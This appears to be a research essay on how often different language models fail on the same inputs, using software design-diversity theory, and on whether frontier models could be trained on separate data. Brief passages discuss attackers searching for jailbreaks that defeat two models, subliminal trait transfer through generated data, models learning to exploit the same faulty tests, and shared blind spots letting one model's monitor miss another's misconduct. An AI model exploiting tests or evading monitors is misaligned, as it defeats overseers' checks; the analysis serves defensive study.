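The coefficient of 0.076 is weaker evidence that architecture makes models err alike than it appears, because the survey's architecture labels are the names of the software classes that run each model, such as "LlamaForCausalLM" and "Qwen2ForCausalLM", rather than descriptions of features like attention or recurrence. Nearly all of these classes are transformers. Only one of the 349 models, Falcon3-Mamba, is a state-space model. HELM includes three Jamba hybrids, but the regression on that leaderboard leaves architecture out.

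The labels don't separate model families cleanly either. Models from the developers DeepSeek and 01.AI are labeled Llama, and so is a Qwen model that someone converted to Llama's format. Many models labeled Qwen2 are modified copies of a few base models from Alibaba. Two copies of the same base model share pretraining data, starting weights and architecture, and any of these could explain why they agree on wrong answers.

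The regression has no variable for shared training data, because most developers do not publish theirs. The "same company" variable is a rough substitute. It also covers shared post-training methods and weights, and different companies can train on the same data without outsiders knowing. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X v3 were both wrong on about 22% of HELM's questions, and they chose the same wrong answer on 99.87% of those. Kim and colleagues know of no public connection between the two models. Agreement that close suggests a common origin of some kind, but the answers alone aren't enough to identify it.

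### Judges and employers that use different models

Shared errors can inflate scores when one model grades another. Kim and colleagues used the most accurate model from each company as a judge and marked other models' answers as correct if they matched the judge's. Each judge overrated models less accurate than itself because it accepted wrong answers that matched its own. The effect was often larger for models from the judge's own company.

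They also simulated employers who screen applicants with different models. Twenty language models rated how well 60 résumés fitted 30 job descriptions, and each employer interviewed the quarter of applicants its model rated highest. If the 20 employers chose independently, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews ($0.75^{20}$). When the employers used different language models, about 20% got none.

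Some of those applicants may have been unsuited to the job, and good models should agree about them. To look for shared mistakes, the researchers rated 450 of the résumé-job pairs by hand and subtracted their ratings from the models' scores. For a typical pair of models from different companies, these differences still had a correlation of about 0.65. Part of that correlation could come from the human ratings, since an odd rating shifts every model's apparent error in the same direction.

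### Correcting for tempting answers

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, removed some of the agreement that tempting options cause. They tested 38 models, which form 703 pairs, on ten benchmarks and had each model answer every question five times. Their starting point is $S$, the share of paired answers with at least one error in which both models gave the same wrong answer. They compare it with

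$$E = \frac{p_A\,p_B}{p_A + p_B - p_A\,p_B}\,h, \qquad \kappa = \frac{S - E}{1 - E}.$$

The fraction is the chance that both models are wrong, given that at least one is, if their errors are independent. The two models' error rates are $p_A$ and $p_B$, and $h$ is how often wrong answers from the other 36 models coincide on the same questions. If every model tends to choose the same wrong option, $h$ is high and the pair's agreement on that option raises $\kappa$ only a little. For example, if each model is wrong 20% of the time and $h$ is 50%, then $E$ is 5.6%, and an observed share of 15% gives a $\kappa$ of 0.10.

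The correction uses each model's overall error rate, so it does not remove the effect of shared difficulty. Suppose two models always answer the same 80% of questions correctly, and each fails at random on half of the rest. Each has an error rate of 10%, so if their errors were independent, both would fail on 1% of questions. They actually both fail on 5%, only because some questions are harder than others. Difficulty tends to raise every pair's score, though, so it distorts comparisons between pairs less than it distorts the scores themselves.

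Tieman and Markou wanted to know whether models that write differently also fail differently. They collected 50 responses from each model to each of 100 open-ended prompts, then measured how different two models' responses were by compressing them. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of a text $x$, and $xy$ is two texts joined together, the distance is

$$\mathrm{NCD}(x,y) = \frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

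If two texts each compress to 100 bytes and compress to 130 bytes together, they share many patterns and their distance is 0.3. If they compress to 190 bytes together, the distance is 0.9. The researchers repeated this with the bytes of each response shuffled, and subtracted the part of the distance that could be predicted from the shuffled text. The remainder reflects the order of the characters rather than which ones a model uses most.

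Pairs of models with more diverse writing shared fewer failures. The rank correlation between writing diversity and shared failures was −0.216 (95% interval −0.309 to −0.122), after controlling for accuracy and for how similar the responses were in meaning. The correlation was negative on all ten benchmarks, though on six of them its 95% interval included zero. Average $\kappa$ fell from 0.167 in the least diverse fifth of pairs to 0.086 in the most diverse fifth. Differences in meaning alone did not predict fewer shared failures, since $\kappa$ was about 0.14 at both ends of that scale.

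A correlation of this size accounts for only about 5% of the variation that the controls leave unexplained. The result also depends on the shuffling step, because the raw compression distance had a weak association in the opposite direction. Tieman and Markou measured diversity using only the models' responses, so it could come from pretraining data, architecture, post-training or how a provider samples text. Someone choosing a second model could still use the measure as a rough guide, since it requires only those responses.

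### Forecasts of the same events

Different models can also make similar errors outside multiple-choice tests, such as in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all now old models, for the probability of 568 events from the forecasting site Metaculus whose outcomes were already known. Each model's error was its forecast minus the outcome, which counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The correlation between errors was 0.82 for GPT-4o and Claude, 0.75 for GPT-4o and Gemini, and 0.74 for Claude and Gemini. Removing questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training made little difference.

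Spiro concludes that the three models behave almost like a single forecaster. But subtracting the same outcome from both forecasts creates a correlation by itself. Suppose half the events happen and two forecasters choose probabilities at random, with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.2. Their forecasts have nothing to do with each other, but the correlation between their errors is

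$$\frac{0.25}{0.25 + 0.2^2} \approx 0.86,$$

where 0.25 is the variance of the outcomes. The real models forecast better than that, which changes the calculation, but a correlation of about 0.8 is still weak evidence of a shared flaw.

The models did all overestimate how likely events were, on average by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude and 14 for Gemini. This might reflect something they all learned, or it might only mean that they stayed near 50% when unsure and most of the events did not happen.

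Spiro also compared the models' average errors by topic with those human forecasters made before ChatGPT appeared. The correlation was 0.87, which Spiro takes as a sign that the models inherited human biases from their training text. But the comparison covers only five topics, and some of the resemblance may again come from the calculation, because the people and the models were forecasting events with the same outcomes. Spiro suggests that overlapping web text, similar post-training and the transformer design may have contributed to the models' shared errors, but the study cannot separate their effects.

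## How much independence a second architecture adds when the data are shared

Released models fail together more often than they would by chance, but they differ in too many ways to show how much changing the architecture alone would reduce these shared failures. Engineers of safety-critical software studied a similar problem in the 1980s, when they asked whether two teams who wrote the same program separately would make different mistakes. Their theory gives a way to calculate the answer.

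### Why separate development does not give independent failures

In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) imagine a large population of programs written to one specification. For each input $x$, let $\theta(x)$ be the share of those programs that fail on it. For neural networks, the population can be all the models that one combination of architecture, data and objective would produce from different random starts.

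Now draw two models at random from this population. On any particular input they fail independently, so both fail with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaging over inputs gives

$$P(\text{both fail}) = \mathbb{E}[\theta(X)^2] = \big(\mathbb{E}[\theta(X)]\big)^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta(X)).$$

The first term is the rate under independence. The variance is never negative, and it is zero only if every input is equally hard. Suppose 40% of models fail on one half of the inputs and 60% fail on the other half. Each model fails half the time on average, but two models both fail 26% of the time rather than 25%. If the first model fails, the input is more likely to be a hard one, so the second is more likely to fail too.

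The gap can be much larger when most inputs are easy. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an example in which a single program fails 0.58% of the time. If two programs failed independently, they would both fail 0.003% of the time, but in the example they both fail 0.37% of the time. No program fails on the input that makes up 99% of the traffic, so all the failures occur on the remaining 1%.

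Real programs behave this way too. Littlewood and colleagues describe an experiment in which John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 separately written programs on a million test cases. The programs failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if they failed independently. Majority votes among three programs were still about ten times as reliable on average as single programs, though some of those trios were less reliable than some of the single programs.

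### What a deliberately different method can add

Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the theory to programs written by different methods. If $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are the failure probabilities under methods A and B, then

$$P(A \text{ and } B) = \mathbb{E}[\theta_A]\,\mathbb{E}[\theta_B] + \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

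The covariance between two methods' failures can be negative, so in principle they can fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Suppose half the inputs require retrieving an exact item from a long document, and half require tracking a variable's value through many changes. A recurrent model fails on 18% of the first kind and 2% of the second, and a transformer has the reverse failure rates. Each fails on 10% of inputs overall. If their failures are independent within each kind, both fail on 0.36% of inputs, compared with 1% if their failures were independent across all inputs.

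Nobody should count on negative covariance. Littlewood and colleagues saw no way to justify assuming it in a real project. *Exploring Resiliency to Natural Image Corruptions in Deep Learning using Design Diversity* (2023), which applies the theory to image networks, overstates the theory by concluding that methods with different weak points will have negatively correlated failures, when the theory shows only that they can.

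The two formulas also give an exact meaning to the independence that a second architecture adds. If A and B have the same average failure rate, replacing a second training run of A with a run of B lowers joint failure by

$$\operatorname{Var}(\theta_A) - \operatorname{Cov}(\theta_A,\theta_B).$$

The baseline for judging a second architecture is a second run of the same architecture, not a single model. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found that changing an image classifier's architecture made errors less alike than retraining it from a new random start did. The models whose errors differed most tended to differ in both training objective and training data.

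These formulas also apply to code that language models write. *Effectiveness of LLM-based Software Diversity for Reliability Improvement* (Almeida, Gashi and colleagues, 2026) paired programs from 14 language models with each other and with older human-written ones, counting a pair as failing only if both programs failed. On one task, where programs failed 1 time in 10,000 on average, independence would have made a pair 10,000 times as reliable as a single program. Human pairs were 168 times as reliable, language-model pairs 3,345 times, and mixed pairs 6,342 times. Some groups of mixed pairs on that task were more reliable than independence would predict. On a harder task, where the average failure rate was 1 in 100,000, mixed pairs were only 407 times as reliable as a single program, compared with 100,000 times under independence.

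Almeida and colleagues think overlapping training text probably explains why language models aren't fully independent. Their experiment can't test whether a second architecture would add independence, because the only state-space model, Falcon-Mamba, got nearly every program wrong.

### Two models that each fail on 10% of inputs

Suppose two models with different architectures each fail on 10% of inputs. If their failures are independent, both fail on 1%.

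Now suppose the inputs are trivia questions, and a flaw in the shared training text makes both models fail on the same 8% of them. On the other 92%, each model fails independently at whatever rate brings its total to 10%. If $s$ is the shared part and $p$ is each model's total failure rate, then

$$P(\text{both fail}) = s + \frac{(p-s)^2}{1-s} = 0.08 + \frac{0.02^2}{0.92} \approx 8.04\%.$$

The second model removes less than a fifth of the first model's failures. If the shared flaw covers only 2% of inputs, the share of inputs on which both models fail falls to about 2.65%.

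How much of that improvement comes from the new architecture depends on how often a second copy of the old one would have failed on the same inputs. Suppose the old design itself causes failures on another 6% of inputs, whatever the random initialization. Two copies then have shared causes of failure on 8% of inputs and, with chance overlap, both fail on 8.04%. Changing one copy's architecture lowers joint failure to 2.65%, a reduction of about 5.4 percentage points. If the old design causes none of the failures, a second copy also lowers joint failure to 2.65%, and a new architecture adds nothing.

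Further architectures cannot remove the shared part. With $N$ models,

$$P(\text{all fail}) = s + (1-s)\left(\frac{p-s}{1-s}\right)^{N},$$

and only the second term shrinks as $N$ grows. With a 2% shared flaw, three models all fail on 2.05% of inputs and five on just over 2.00%. If the shared flaw covers 8%, even a third model makes almost no difference.

Eckhardt and Lee point out that in majority voting, if more than half of all possible versions fail on an input, adding voters makes a wrong result more likely. Asking more models about a popular misconception could therefore make the wrong answer look better supported.

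### How many independent models a panel is worth

Researchers often summarise shared errors as an effective number of independent models. Score each model 1 when it is wrong and 0 when it is right, and let $r$ be the average correlation between two models' scores. Correlation multiplies the variance of the panel's average error by $1+(N-1)r$, so the panel has the same variance as

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

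independent models. Five models with $r=0.6$ are worth $5/3.4$, or about 1.5. However many models someone adds, the number cannot exceed $1/r$, which here is about 1.7.

Recent measurements are not much better than this example. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two responses was better. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, so the three were worth 1.41 independent judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that nine models from seven families were worth 2.18. All nine gave the wrong label on 51 of 1,000 items, where independence predicted fewer than one. (Some of these may be defensible answers, since the "right" label was the majority choice of 100 people who often disagreed.)

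The effective number describes the variance of an average, and it can badly misstate the chance that every model fails. With the 2% shared flaw above, the correlation is 0.18, so five models count as about 2.9 independent ones. If 2.9 independent models each failed on 10% of inputs, they would all fail together on about 0.13% of inputs. The five actual models all fail together on 2.00%, about 15 times as often.

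A higher effective number doesn't guarantee better decisions either. When Hossain and colleagues added five smaller open-weight judges to six frontier ones, the effective number rose from 1.88 to 3.83. The larger panel's majority was right 91.5% of the time, but GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%. A weaker model may not improve a majority vote even if it fails on different inputs.

### Which failures a second architecture changes

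Tieman and Markou argue that diversity should be judged against the particular failure it is meant to prevent. A single overall correlation is therefore a poor guide when deciding whether to add a second model. The table groups failures by what would make the second model fail on different inputs from the first.

| Kind of failure | What the second model needs | Does a new architecture alone help? |
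|---|---|---|
| False beliefs and stereotypes common in the text | Different text, or later training or tools that correct them | Very little |
| Losing an exact item from a long prompt | Attention, or another look at the document | Yes, if the first model has no attention |
| Losing track of a value through many changes | Suitable recurrent layers, written reasoning or a tool | Yes, with the right recurrent layers |
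| Recalling a fact in only one direction | An objective that predicts in both directions, or text that does | Probably not |
| Answers that the data leave open | A new random start or a different inductive bias | Sometimes |
| Failures that an attacker provokes | Immunity to the particular attack | Only if the attack depends on the first design |

When a false belief or stereotype is widespread in the training text, nearly every training run of either architecture will learn it. Both $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$ are then close to 1 on the same questions, and the covariance is almost as large as the variance.

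A second architecture adds the most independence when errors come from memory limits. Pairing Mamba with a transformer should prevent many joint failures at looking up numbers in long phone books. Pairing the transformer with a hybrid instead would help much less on this task, though it could still help with state tracking if the hybrid's recurrent layers allow negative eigenvalues.

A different training objective matters more than a different architecture for facts that a model recalls in only one direction. For these facts, a diffusion model trained from scratch is therefore a better second model than a hybrid trained to predict the next token.

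As written reasoning and tools remove failures of memory and state tracking, a larger share of the remaining failures comes from shared data or shared post-training. Adding a second architecture therefore removes a smaller share of the total. The high correlation among accurate frontier judges fits this explanation, but Hossain and colleagues did not identify what caused the correlation.

### Rare and deliberate failures

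Like the training loss, these formulas average over inputs, so rare kinds of prompt get almost no weight. Suppose two models fail together on 1% of ordinary prompts and on every instance of one kind of jailbreak, which makes up 1 in 10,000 prompts. The jailbreak raises their average joint failure rate only from 1% to about 1.01%, but an attacker who sends nothing else succeeds every time.

Littlewood and colleagues warn that a measurement of reliability applies only to the mix of inputs in the test. They also calculate that it takes about 46,000 tests without a failure to show, with 99% confidence, that a system fails at most once in 10,000 times. If a kind of prompt accounts for 1 in 10,000 prompts, a random sample of 46,000 would contain only about five of that kind. That is too few to measure precisely how often two models both fail on such prompts, so researchers have to test rare kinds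 separately.

Hossain and colleagues found that when errors were concentrated in a vulnerable subgroup of judges, the measured average correlation could fall while majority decisions became less reliable. Fixing known failures may also reduce diversity. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines this trade-off for ordinary programs. If two developers train against the same public collection of jailbreaks, both models may improve but keep the same weaknesses to attacks outside it.

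Against deliberate attacks, the protection a second model adds depends on whether any prompt defeats both models and how hard such a prompt is to find. A second architecture can help when an attack exploits one design, such as an input that makes a recurrent model lose earlier information. It helps less when both models had the same gap in their safety training. An automated attack may succeed even if few prompts defeat both models. If 1% of the prompts that defeat the first model also defeat the second, an attacker needs about 100 prompts that defeat the first, on average, to find one that defeats both.

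## Whether frontier models could be trained on separate data

Giving a second model a different architecture does little to prevent errors that both models learn from the same text. Training the second model on different text would address those errors directly, but a frontier model needs trillions of tokens, and developers already use much of the good text on the web.

### How much text there is to divide

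*Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* lists training data for open-weight models up to February 2026. Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion tokens, Zhipu AI trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion, and the Allen Institute for AI trained Olmo 3 32B on about 6 trillion. The larger model in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) used 33 trillion.

Villalobos, Ho and colleagues estimated the supply of web text in *Will we run out of data?* (2022) and later updated their figures to 2024. They put Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, at 130 trillion tokens and the pages search engines index at 510 trillion. They believe only 10–40% of web text is good enough to train on. Common Crawl would then supply 13 to 52 trillion usable tokens, or about one corpus of Qwen3's size. The indexed web would supply 51 to 204 trillion, enough for one to six. The true range is wider, because the 95% interval for the indexed web runs from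 130 to 2,100 trillion tokens.

The summary in Epoch AI's *Will we run out of data?* gives a usable stock of about 300 trillion tokens, which counts the same text several times because developers can train on it more than once. The total looks like enough for eight such corpora, but the amount of distinct text is smaller.

If each model needed a smaller corpus, the available data could supply more separate ones. *Spend 80% of Your LLM Compute on Data, Not Training* reports that Olmo 3 32B matches Qwen3 32B with about a sixth of the tokens. This doesn't show that Qwen3's corpus could be split into six equally good ones, because much of the benefit of a small corpus comes from picking the best pages, and two developers with separate corpora can't both have the best pages.

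There is far more private text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about a quadrillion tokens, but using them would violate people's privacy, the quality is probably lower, and rival companies control the platforms. *AI’s data scarcity problem can be solved through existing techniques*, a position paper from OpenMined, adds that owners withhold data because anyone who hands over a copy loses control of every later use. (Its own estimate of the amount is unreliable. It puts all human writing at 150 trillion tokens a day, but email and instant messages alone at 1,850 trillion.)

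### What a split costs

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula that predicts a transformer's loss in nats from its number of parameters $N$ and training tokens $D$:

$$L(N,D) = 1.69 + \frac{406.4}{N^{0.34}} + \frac{410.7}{D^{0.28}}.$$

The last term is the loss added by having limited data. It is 0.084 nats at 15 trillion tokens and 0.102 at 7.5 trillion, so halving the corpus raises the loss by about 0.018 nats if the model stays the same size. Dividing the corpus among five models raises each one's loss by about 0.048 nats. An extra 0.018 nats means the model typically gives the correct token a probability about 1.8% lower in relative terms.

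In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) found problems with the original fit and refitted the formula. Their version roughly halves both estimates.

A developer could make up for the missing text with a larger model. The table shows the calculation for a model with 405 billion parameters, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3.1. Training compute is roughly proportional to parameters times tokens, so training a model twice as large on half the text takes about the same compute.

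| | 2022 formula | 2024 refit |
|---|---|---|
| Halving 15 trillion tokens: extra loss | 0.018 | 0.009 |
| Model size needed to make up for it | 4.3 times | 1.9 times |
| Training compute for each model | 2.2 times | About the same |
| Five-way split: extra loss | 0.048 | 0.025 |
| Model size needed to make up for it | No size is enough | 11.5 times |
| Training compute for each model | – | 2.3 times |

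Under the 2022 formula, even an infinitely large model would lower the loss by only 0.046 nats, which is less than the five-way split adds. The two fits disagree this much partly because both extrapolate. The training runs that Hoffmann and colleagues used for their fit had at most about 500 billion tokens each, a thirtieth of the corpus in this example. A larger model also costs more every time someone uses it, which the table leaves out.

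A more efficient architecture could recover some of the performance lost by training on less data. Merrill and colleagues measured a 35% saving in tokens for Olmo Hybrid, so a hybrid trained on half of a transformer's corpus would perform only somewhat worse than the transformer.

There is also little evidence that an architecture needs a particular corpus to do well. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* describes small models trained on every combination of seven model recipes and seven public corpora from 2019 to 2025. Adding an effect for each recipe to an effect for each corpus explained 88% of the variation in test scores. But all the recipes, from GPT-2 to OLMo 2, were transformers, so the experiment did not test recurrent or diffusion models.

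### Reading the same text again

Repetition is a much cheaper remedy than a larger model. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, estimated how much fresh text a repeated corpus is worth. If a corpus has $U$ unique tokens and the model sees it $R$ more times after the first pass, its effective size is

$$D' = U + U R^*\left(1 - e^{-R/R^*}\right), \qquad R^* \approx 15.4.$$

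Training twice on half a corpus is about as good as training once on 98% of the full corpus. According to the 2022 formula, this repetition reduces the extra loss from 0.018 nats to less than 0.001. Training five times on a fifth of the corpus is about as good as training once on 90% of it, and the extra loss falls from 0.048 nats to about 0.002. Muennighoff and colleagues add a further penalty for models that are large relative to their unique data, which would raise the 0.002 figure a little. Each model uses as much compute as it would on the full corpus, so someone who was going to train two models anyway could separate their data with almost no increase in average loss.

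Three things weaken this conclusion. Muennighoff and colleagues tested models of up to 9 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. A developer who already makes several passes over the corpus gains less from additional ones. Average loss also gives little weight to rare facts, and a model won't learn a fact that appears only in the other half of the data, no matter how many times it is trained on its own half.

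Prabhudesai and colleagues (2025) found in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings* that repeated text remained almost as useful as new text for about 100 passes when training diffusion models, compared with about four for autoregressive models. The diffusion models needed much more compute to benefit from repetition, and the experiments were small. Still, a diffusion model is a natural choice for a small separate corpus, especially since its objective can also reduce the reversal curse.

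### Text written by other models

Developers also get more training data by having models write or rewrite text. *Synthetic Pretraining Tracker* reports that 8 trillion of the 17 trillion tokens used to train Arcee's Trinity Large were synthetic. Web and question-answering text makes up only about a quarter, by size, of the training datasets that *K2-Horizon* (2026) lists. Most of the rest is worked solutions, rewrites, dialogue and examples of reasoning or planning.

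Synthetic text can connect corpora that look separate. NVIDIA used one of Alibaba's Qwen3 models for all the rephrasing in Nemotron 3 Nano's corpus, and this rephrasing produced about 2.1 trillion tokens. Other developers train on NVIDIA's datasets, which make up about 70% of the corpus for *Motif 3* (2026). The *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes English web text taken mainly from one of these datasets. The Qwen3 model's mistakes could therefore reach models whose developers never used it.

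Filtering out visible mistakes may not be enough. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls and had it generate lists of numbers. A second model fine-tuned on those numbers named owls as its favourite animal much more often, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models came from different base models, so it is mainly a risk for developers who share a starting model, while ordinary mistakes in the text can pass to any model trained on it.

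A developer could avoid text from other companies' models by generating all its synthetic text in-house. But Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) notes that purely synthetic data often works less well than a mix of synthetic and human text. Each corpus would therefore still need its own human writing.

### Random splits and splits by source

The easiest split assigns each document to one of two corpora at random. If a claim appears in $m$ documents, the probability that both corpora contain it is

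$$1 - 2^{1-m}.$$

If documents are split randomly and evenly between two corpora, the chance that a claim appears in both is 0 for a claim in one document, 50% for two, 94% for five and 99.8% for ten. A random split separates obscure facts but leaves common misconceptions in both corpora. Broad statistics also stay almost the same, which is why image generators trained on disjoint sets of faces produced nearly the same pictures. Each model might fill some of the other's gaps on obscure facts, but each would learn fewer of them.

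Splitting the data by source makes the corpora more different. One model could learn from books and research papers and the other from forums and news, but each would be weak on some subjects. In the experiments for *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, models trained on The Pile, which includes medical papers, patents and legal opinions, did worse on general multiple-choice questions than models trained on a much smaller set of pages linked from Reddit. The gap might close at larger scale, since the smaller set has only about 9 billion tokens.

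Books could add text from outside the web. TMTPost's *AI公司，批量抢购旧书* (2026) reports that AI companies are buying used books in orders of 1,000 to a million. If an average book has 100,000 tokens, a million books contain 100 billion, or about 0.3% of Qwen3's training data. A developer would need many orders that large to build a separate corpus, though a few could add facts missing from the web.

Removing a single subject from the training data is more precise. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data of 6.9-billion-parameter models. This greatly reduced the models' knowledge of the subject without noticeably harming their other abilities. A targeted change to the corpus can therefore have a lasting effect on a model's knowledge, but removing dangerous knowledge is easier than removing a misconception that appears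 in passing on millions of pages.

### Splits by language, date and licence

Splitting the data by language would quickly exhaust the available text in every language except English. Stan (2026) reports in *China's new AI bottleneck isn't chips* that Chinese makes up 1.3% of web content. If the same share applies to tokens, the indexed web has about 6.6 trillion tokens of Chinese, of which perhaps 0.7 to 2.7 trillion are good enough to use. Errors also spread between languages through translation, so a model trained only on Chinese text would probably share some of an English model's false beliefs and lack others.

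Splitting training data by date gives the greatest contrast between models but leaves the least text to train on. In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe a 13-billion-parameter model trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, and a twin trained on modern web text. The historical model did worse on standard tests, even after the researchers allowed for questions about later events, but the two performed similarly on basic language understanding and arithmetic. Ranke-4B is a family of 4-billion-parameter models, each trained on 80 billion tokens, with cutoff dates between 1913 and 1946.

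Such models cannot repeat a misconception that arose after their cutoff, but they learn the errors and prejudices of their period. They would be poorly suited to reviewing code alongside a frontier model. They are more useful for research on which behaviour persists when the training text changes drastically.

Selecting text by licence has produced some of the largest alternative corpora. For *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), Kandpal, Lester and colleagues collected 8 terabytes of openly licensed and public-domain text from 30 sources. Their 7-billion-parameter models, trained on 1 and 2 trillion tokens, roughly matched the first two generations of Llama at that size. The models did worse on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, possibly because the corpus has few personal blogs and similar pages. Common Corpus, from the French company Pleias, has about 2 trillion tokens, many from old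 newspapers and books. Pleias used it to train models of up to 3 billion parameters.

An openly licensed corpus can still overlap with other developers' training data. The Common Pile includes Wikipedia, which most other developers also use. A developer who trains on the Common Pile can't keep its training set separate from another model's on its own, because the other model's developer would have to give up Wikipedia and every other openly licensed source.

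FlexOlmo (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI, is designed for data owners who don't want to pool their data. Each owner trains an expert module alongside a frozen copy of a public model, and the modules are later combined. *What is LLM Pretraining?* reports a 41% improvement over the public model. The method makes private data easier to use, but all the modules start from the same public model and may share its errors. For the modules to fail independently, each owner would also need a separate starting model.

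These projects provide few direct measurements of shared mistakes. No published study seems to have compared how often two large language models fail on the same inputs when trained on the same text versus systematically different text. Researchers could test this with four small models of the same architecture, training two on one corpus and two on another, then comparing pairs that share a corpus with pairs that don't.

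### Separate documents that teach the same thing

Two documents can make all the same factual claims in different sentences. Thousands of sites rewrite the same news agency report, and textbooks repeat one another. A synthetic corpus can have the same problem. Pleias trained two small models entirely on SYNTH, a set of 200 billion tokens generated from 50,000 Wikipedia articles, so the models could pick up Wikipedia's errors even if SYNTH contained no web pages.

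Stereotypes are even harder to separate, because two corpora that describe the same society will both contain them. A developer who wants to change a stereotype has to edit or select text for that purpose, as in the experiments that swapped pronouns.

Post-training would have to be separate as well. Two models with different pretraining data could still learn the same bad habit if they trained on the same company's preference labels or had the same model score their answers. In *Introducing talkie*, for example, Levine and colleagues kept modern text out of their historical model's pretraining as far as they could, then used a Claude model to judge its answers during post-training.

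Forethought describes data companies that sell expert demonstrations and startups that build reinforcement learning tasks from real software. If two developers buy the same tasks, both models may learn to exploit the same faulty test. But post-training datasets are much smaller than pretraining corpora, so separate labels, judges and tasks should be easier to arrange. Differences in post-training data would matter most for refusals and other behavior that models learn mainly at that stage.

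### What partial separation could buy

Training frontier models on entirely separate data looks impractical, but developers could separate part of it. Two models might share general web text but use different books, licensed collections, synthetic text and post-training. This would keep most of the shared knowledge that makes both models useful while varying the sources that developers control most closely.

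In the earlier example, two models that each failed on 10% of inputs both failed on 8.04%, because a flaw in their shared text made both fail on 8%. If partial separation cuts the shared part to 6% but raises each model's failure rate to 11%, both fail on about 6.3%, so the pair is safer even though each model is worse. If the shared part stays at 8% and each model's failure rate still rises to 11%, joint failure rises to 8.1%, and the developer gains nothing from the separation.

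Critics of separation therefore have a good argument when the split is random or the new corpus repeats the old one's content. Separation is easier to defend when developers can name the shared errors they want to remove and find sources without them. For example, a company worried about outdated medical advice could train one model on a carefully checked medical collection. The company would also have reason to give both models that collection, which would improve each of them, but they would then share any errors it contains.

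### Who would pay

The largest developers can afford the compute for a second training run. DeepSeek-V4-Pro uses 49 billion parameters per token and trained on 33 trillion tokens. At the usual six operations per parameter per token, its training took about $10^{25}$ operations. That would cost roughly $14 million on Nvidia H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, at an assumed $2 per chip per hour. This estimate excludes failed runs, experiments, staff, data and post-training, and the largest closed models probably cost many times more. But Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

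Writing a new corpus by hand would be far more expensive. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that 10 million people typing full time could produce 70 trillion words a year, at a cost of hundreds of billions of dollars. At that rate, more than 2 million people would have to type for a year to produce a corpus of 20 trillion tokens, or about 16 trillion words.

Weak incentives are a bigger obstacle to training on separate data than cost. A developer that owns a good collection will usually want its best model to learn from all of it, especially if Forethought is right that limited data are already reducing the gains from larger pretraining runs. The benefit of independence goes mostly to customers who combine models from several companies. Developers have a more direct reason to pay for independence when they use one of their own models to monitor another, because a blind spot shared by both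 models could hide misconduct.

Training data may also become more separate for other reasons. Stan describes a Chinese government plan to build national AI datasets by 2028 in response to a shortage of Chinese text. Exclusive licensing deals and privately owned platforms could also give companies different data. Their models might still make the same mistakes, particularly if the companies continue to train on most of the same public web data.

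Customers would have trouble checking a claim that two models were trained on separate data. DeepSeek says only that its models learn from public internet text and licensed data, and The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage* notes that the V4 report names no datasets or licence sources. A large customer or a government could require developers to let an auditor compare their datasets, including synthetic text and post-training data. Without an audit, customers can still give both models the same questions from their own work and count how often both get the same question wrong.
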